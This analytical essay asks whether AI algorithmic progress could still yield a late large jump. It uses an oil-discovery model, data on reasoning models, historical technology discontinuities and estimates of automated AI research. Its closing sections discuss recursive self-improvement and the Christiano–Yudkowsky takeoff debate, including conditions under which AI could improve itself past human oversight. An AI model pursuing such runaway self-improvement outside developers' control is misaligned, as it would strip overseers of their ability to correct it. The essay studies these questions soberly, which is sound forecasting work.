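Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is a misleading name for the improvement that added computation doesn't explain. Developers once trained models on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more, and use other models to generate it.

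Patel and Han's experiments support this at small scale. At 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was worth 12×, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe was worth 3.7×. Their yearly figure implies that both changes together were worth about 15×, well below the product of the two, 44×. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too, and that the main benefit of newer recipes may be that they make very large training runs possible.

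Byrnes offers a rough check using nanochat, a project that matched the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests the saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data, though these figures are guesses that fit the total, not measurements.

If data belongs in the discovery record, its 12× would be one of the largest entries. But it comes from years of work on collecting and filtering text, so an analyst could enter it as one large advance or as dozens of small ones. Dozens of small entries would add a long, steady climb to the curve, with no late jump.

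### Reasoning models as a late large find

The best candidate for a late large find is the *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, seven years after the Transformer. Developers train such models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much initial training to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. If added to the table of eight finds, reasoning would be the most recent entry and, at 2023 scale, the second-largest.

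However, the other entries measure error in predicting text, while this one measures success on tests that suit reasoning. Only about half the benefit seems to come from the reinforcement learning, and the rest from letting the model think for longer, which uses more computation for every answer. A gain of 10× may not be unusual for methods that developers apply after initial training. Epoch AI's review lists a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues that put most such methods at 5× to 30× each.

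The broader record of AI capabilities shows a change at about the right time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after, and warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

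Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the link with reasoning more directly, by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each kind predicts later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures, and for these the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

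Reasoning models produced a step, as a single giant field does on a creaming curve, and a steeper slope, as a new play does. Epoch AI later found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This looks more like the opening of a new play than the discovery of one giant field.

That play may also have been hard to open much earlier. Ho argues that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had already had the idea. If a serious search for it could begin only once large models existed, then reasoning came late in the history of language models but early in its own play.

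Ideas, computation and data all changed within the same few months, and the evidence doesn't cleanly separate their effects. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning at about the same time. Initial training computation seems to explain the least. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 137 on the index in February 2025, while o1 had scored 142 two months earlier. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training computation grew little, and considers better data the likelier cause. But developers publish little about the computation they use for reinforcement learning. The effect of the data also can't be separated from that of the idea, because problems with checkable answers were of limited use until someone knew how to train on them.

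The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position in the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, and that the jumps between leaders have become more frequent but smaller. This doesn't show that research advances are getting smaller, because a company that releases a model every two months instead of once a year will show smaller jumps even if its research moves at the same pace.

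### Whether AI research is unusually lumpy

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using citations to test how lumpy AI progress is, which avoids having to measure any single advance. If AI progress came in larger lumps than progress elsewhere, a few papers in the field should attract an unusually large share of the citations. Studies of many disciplines have found nearly the same distribution of citations in most of them, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson therefore expected machine learning to be no lumpier than other fields, where most of the value comes from many small innovations.

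Eliezer Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the game of Go and still surpassed its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence about the overall distribution of advances, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence about earthquakes in general, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson himself raised one objection to the citation test. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. If so, every field would show the same curve, however lumpy its actual advances were. He thought this unlikely and suggested that the value of patents might be a better measure. A commenter objected that early work on the atomic bomb produced no explosive yield until the combined pieces suddenly gave 22 kilotons. Citations to each contribution would not have revealed the jump.

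Another weakness of the test is that researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which can make citation counts very unequal even when the papers differ little in value. Hanson's conclusion about machine learning was also a prediction, not the result of a count. Even if he is right, fields with the same curve as machine learning have had large advances, and the curve doesn't show whether those advances came early or late.

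Direct measurements from older areas of computing give his view some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace cautioned that her examples probably overstate normal progress, because people notice and measure the problems that are advancing fastest.

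### Missing and unproven finds

Developers have had more time to learn the value of older ideas. They have now run the Transformer at thousands of times its 2017 scale, while an idea from last year has had only a few trials. If recent ideas also gain value with scale, their published sizes are too low and the record will show a false decline.

The whole record lacks small finds. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every leading company regularly discovers improvements, often worth about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and occasionally about 10×. Ten unpublished improvements of 1.2× would multiply to about 6.2×, almost enough to close the 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360× and the original 22,000×. Leaving out small finds makes advances look larger and fewer than they are.

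The occasional 10× finds that Amodei describes matter more for the chance of a late jump. If companies still make them, large advances haven't stopped but are missing from the public record. But Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figures count some progress twice. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because the chips have to communicate, and then recover it with clever programming. Amodei might count the recovery as a gain, although it only restores the earlier efficiency.

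Secrecy affects the newest ideas most. A commenter on Byrnes's article claimed that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched two openly published model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes replied that DeepMind could have had better data, since Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, but that it might also have had undisclosed methods. Either way, outsiders couldn't identify the advantage from the published paper.

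The published list is incomplete even for methods that companies have disclosed. The commenter who mentioned Gopher also named 15 methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and claimed that one of them, a training method called Muon, is worth about 2× by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023. The flat end of the AI curve therefore resembles the flat ends in Drew, Grender and Turner's atlas, which appeared because the database didn't yet include the latest discoveries.

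## Estimating the chance of a late large jump in AI

The invented pool of 111 fields can also stand for research ideas. It holds one giant idea of size 100, ten medium ones of size 10 and a hundred small ones of size 1, and the discoverability exponent β is 1. The calculations below illustrate how a forecast works, but they are not estimates for AI, because nobody knows how many ideas of each size remain.

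### The old pool and a new one

After about 10 finds, there is a 0.6 percent chance that the giant is still undiscovered and about a 0.2 percent chance that the next find will be the giant.

Suppose instead that a second pool with the same contents has just opened. It adds 300 to the roughly 155 left in the old pool, and its giant accounts for 100 of the combined 455. The next find then has about a 22 percent chance of being a giant if researchers search both pools together, or a one in three chance if they all move to the new one.

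A forecaster rarely knows whether a pool is about to open. If the chance is 5 percent, the forecast for the next find is

0.05 × 22% + 0.95 × 0.2% = about 1.3%

More than four-fifths of that figure comes from the unlikely case in which a new pool opens. The next table gives results for different chances of a new pool opening before each find, and also for ten finds ahead. It assumes that at most one new pool opens.

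| Chance of an opening before each find | Next find is a giant | At least one giant in the next ten finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 29% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 71% |

Mistakes about the old pool matter much less than mistakes about the chance of an opening. If the old giant were five times as likely to have escaped discovery, the estimate would rise from 1.3 percent to about 2.2 percent. If an opening were five times as likely, the estimate would rise to 5.7 percent.

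The old pool's creaming curve gives almost no information about openings, because the sizes of its finds depend on what was in that pool and how people searched it. The lack of an opening so far is only weak evidence that openings are rare. Ten finds without an opening would happen 60 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent per find, and 11 percent of the time if it were 20 percent. An analyst with a perfectly flat curve could not confidently rule out either rate, though the lower one implies a 29 percent chance of a giant in the next ten finds and the higher one implies a 71 percent chance.

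The alternative is to count how often new pools have opened, as with the waves of deepwater oil discoveries. Suppose that only the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 opened new pools for language models from 2014 through 2026. Two openings in 13 years would imply a 54 percent chance of another within five years. But with only two events, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from one opening in about 54 years to one in less than two, so the five-year chance could be anything from 9 to 94 percent. Someone else might also count one opening or four, and a new pool might not contain a giant.

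### If size matters less, or changes

With β at 0.5, the old pool matters far more. The giant has nearly an even chance of remaining undiscovered after about 10 finds, and the next find is a giant about 3.7 percent of the time. Opening an identical pool raises this only to about 5.5 percent, because explorers are not especially good at picking out the new giant either. A forecaster who believes that researchers can't recognise large ideas should therefore worry less about new pools and more about large ideas that researchers have already overlooked.

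Ideas whose value grows with computation cause a different problem. Suppose that one of the hundred small ideas becomes worth 100 once developers can afford much larger training runs. Until then it looked like every other small idea, so it has a 95 percent chance of still being undiscovered after about 10 finds. If researchers start running their trials at large scale, it has about a 37 percent chance of being the next find. If they keep testing on small models, the chance stays below 1 percent. The Chinchilla correction, which helped only in large training runs, suggests that such ideas exist. More computation can therefore add a very valuable idea to a pool that researchers have already searched for a long time, and a curve based on small experiments would not show it.

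### How often technologies have jumped

Other technologies offer outside evidence on how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it represented. For example, if a trend had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. They called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years and *robust* if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

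Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. About 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. The similar figure of 1.3 percent in the illustration is a coincidence, since it comes from an invented pool rather than historical records.

To choose the trends, AI Impacts started from inventions that its researchers or members of the public suspected of causing a jump, then looked for data on related measures. A random set of trends would probably contain fewer jumps, so AI Impacts describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The bound isn't strict because some records covered only short periods and the researchers may have missed jumps outside them. The events are also unevenly spread, with four of the ten coming from measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

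Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when jumps are measured in years, an advance in a fast-moving field must be very large to count. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a ten-year jump requires a gain of about 59,000×. The Transformer's 352× gain at 2023 scale would count as a jump of just over five years. An advance could therefore surprise every developer and regulator without qualifying as even a moderate jump in a study like this one.

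Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. One would expect this pattern if many jumps come from newly opened pools, which supply further finds as well as the first big one.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the clearest example. Scientists discovered them in 1911, and for decades the record temperature at which one worked rose slowly. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. Its chemistry was surprising, but it was not far above the trend. The next year a related material passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to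 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125. In oil terms, the first find in a new pool was modest and the giant followed within a year. Extending the old curve in 1985 would have missed both finds, but the new class of material gave a short warning in 1986 to anyone who noticed it.

### Large ideas without jumps, and jumps without large ideas

A forecast of large ideas is not enough to predict sudden changes in what AI can do, because a large idea may not cause a sudden change. Some of the most celebrated inventions left no clear jump in the records. Penicillin caused no sudden fall in American deaths from syphilis, because earlier treatments worked and deaths were already falling. Around the time of the printing press, the doubling time for European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but Grace found that this jump was not much larger than others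 in nearby centuries.

Records have also jumped without any large idea. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its engineer wanted to build it. It lost money for years. During the First World War the German army built a gun that could fire shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The gun was a poor weapon, and earlier engineers might have been able to build a similar one if anyone had wanted it.

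Small improvements can also accumulate without affecting a record until they pass a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual progress appeared in the record as a single jump. The first intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic.

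AI systems have similar thresholds. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake. If it succeeds at 97 percent of steps, it finishes about 5 percent of such jobs. If a few minor improvements raise that to 99.5 percent, it finishes about 61 percent. None of the improvements would stand out in a list of discoveries, yet to customers the system would seem to have suddenly started working. A large jump can also come from adding the last missing part of a system, even if that part is the least original one.

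Extra computation alone can make researchers' existing ideas more useful. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability equals the amount of training computation multiplied by either that same amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With algorithms of quality 1,000 and 10 units of computation, capability is 100. Doubling the computation raises capability to 400 without any new ideas.

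The discovery-process model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of a jump, because a large discovery may improve capability slowly and several small ones may add up to a jump. A capability forecast must also account for how often developers release models, how much computation they are about to install and which tasks are close to a threshold.

### What automated research does to a pool

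AI systems now do part of AI research, which increases the yearly search effort. In a closed pool, more effort brings discoveries forward and exhausts the pool sooner. Suppose the first 10 finds in the 111-idea pool took ten years. At the same pace, the next ten years would bring about 7 more, with a total size of 29. With ten times the effort, they would bring about 44, with a total size of 98. The number of finds would be six times as large, but their total size only a little over three times as large, because the average find shrinks from about 4 to about 2. The chance that a giant turns up stays at about 0.6 percent, because extra effort doesn't change whether the pool contains one.

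Extra research raises the chance of a late large advance if it also opens new pools. If openings depend on how much research people and machines do, ten times the research raises a 5 percent yearly chance of an opening to about 40 percent. If openings depend on new chips and data centres, extra research may not bring them forward. Reasoning models are hard to classify because they needed both an idea and a base model large enough to benefit from it.

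Increasing the number of automated researchers tenfold would probably increase search less than tenfold. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which slow ones hold back the rest. If machines already do tasks that account for a third of the research budget, making them infinitely productive at all of those tasks would speed up progress only 2.25-fold, assuming bottlenecks of the strength he considers typical. The limit would be fourfold if AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and 225-fold if it took over 90 percent. His evidence for the strength of the bottlenecks comes from studies of human teams, so machines might face weaker or stronger ones. These initial speed-ups would also fade if new ideas became harder to find as progress continued.

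Agents may also search only part of the pool. In the model that Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose, people can pick from the whole tree but a robot reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of the apples within its reach, and h and a are the search efforts of humans and agents adjusted for their speed, the share of apples left is

λ × exp(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × exp(−h)

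Agents quickly find the advances within their reach, but without human help the share left to find never falls below 1 − λ. When a better model arrives, λ rises and agents make a new burst of finds. The formula has the same form as the one for oil fields in ground that companies have written off. Agents will soon find a large advance if it is within their reach, but if it isn't, even thousands of their finds are no evidence that it doesn't exist, just as wells in one part of a basin are no evidence of what lies in another.

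The examples Cunningham and Shetty collected fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. He said they were real improvements that he had missed, but not novel research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the human-designed training method Muon cut training time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. These cases date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may find improvements that were out of reach for these systems. The estimates are also loose, since Cunningham and Shetty equate what agents can find on a well-studied problem with a week of professional work in one passage and a month in another.

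### How much research AI does in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of its own automation in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it does not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1 percent in March instead.

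The index has limits as a measure of search. Anthropic calls it a prototype and built it from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders can't check. It measures shares of work, not discoveries, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and find half of the important ideas or none of them. It also doesn't measure how much the company's total research has grown.

Whether new pools will open depends more on the kind of work AI automates than on the share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Before a new pool can open, someone has to decide to search a neglected direction, much as Lundin decided to drill next to the Utsira High. On this evidence, automation currently does more to drain known pools than to open new ones. The gaps in choosing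 goals may be closing, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison in which an Anthropic model's research decisions beat people's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

Cunningham and his co-authors on that paper also tried to calculate whether AI progress could feed on itself. They asked when AI would keep speeding up its own improvement even if developers added no staff or training computation. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

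- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index
- the response of capability to more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on the same scale

The middle number must therefore exceed about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must add about 15 percent to research effort. They estimate 9 percent for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point.

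That estimate implies that the process is not yet self-sustaining, but its inputs are unreliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that there is almost no direct evidence for the most important number. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed another Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February risk report, and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

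Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training requires two equally costly processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the cost of that process would only halve the total. Cunningham and his co-authors call this pattern a growth spurt. On a creaming curve, it would look like a pool that agents had emptied very fast.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known disagreement about jumps in AI is between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would still be fast in the everyday sense. He argues that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because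 many people want the profits from such systems and will not leave a large, obvious gain unexploited for long.

Christiano would probably dispute the assumption that an idea delivers its full gain as soon as someone finds it. An explorer may find either a whole oil field or nothing, but the first version of an invention usually works badly and improves with effort. A 100-fold gain that arrived as nearly seven doublings would appear in the record as a series of modest finds. He could therefore accept that a very large idea remains to be found and still expect no large jump.

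Yudkowsky expects that AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability too quickly for the effects to show up in the economy first. He helped to popularise the term *recursive self-improvement*, for an AI that improves the process that produces its own intelligence. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where a small change near a critical threshold makes an enormous difference. The reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, but grows on its own if each causes slightly more than one.

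He would dispute the model's assumption that the searcher is separate from the pool. Finding an oil field doesn't improve the drill. If an AI advance makes the next search more powerful, effort depends on what researchers have already found, and an idea that pushes the process past its threshold matters far more than its efficiency gain suggests. A long record of shrinking finds by human researchers would then be poor evidence about what happens after the threshold is crossed.

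Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret human evolution differently. Yudkowsky points out that humans gained vastly more power than chimpanzees from a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so a jump in that ability is less surprising than one in something that many people are trying to improve. AI Impacts' figures give Christiano some support. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and uncertain ones. Trends in measures closer to what people wanted from a product averaged 0.3, although only six trends were in that group.

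Nuclear weapons are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500. The United States was spending heavily to build the bomb, so heavy spending was not enough to make progress smooth. But that spending began suddenly, after a recent discovery in physics, whereas AI companies have been increasing their investment for years.

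The return that Cunningham and his co-authors put at 9 percent per index point could give some warning of which view is right. Grace argues that someone who had compared the trends in rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted the missile jump of 1957. Similarly, a return that rose a little with each new model would give developers warning before it reached the 15 percent threshold, but a jump from 9 to 20 percent in one release would not. Outsiders currently have little chance of seeing either change, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.
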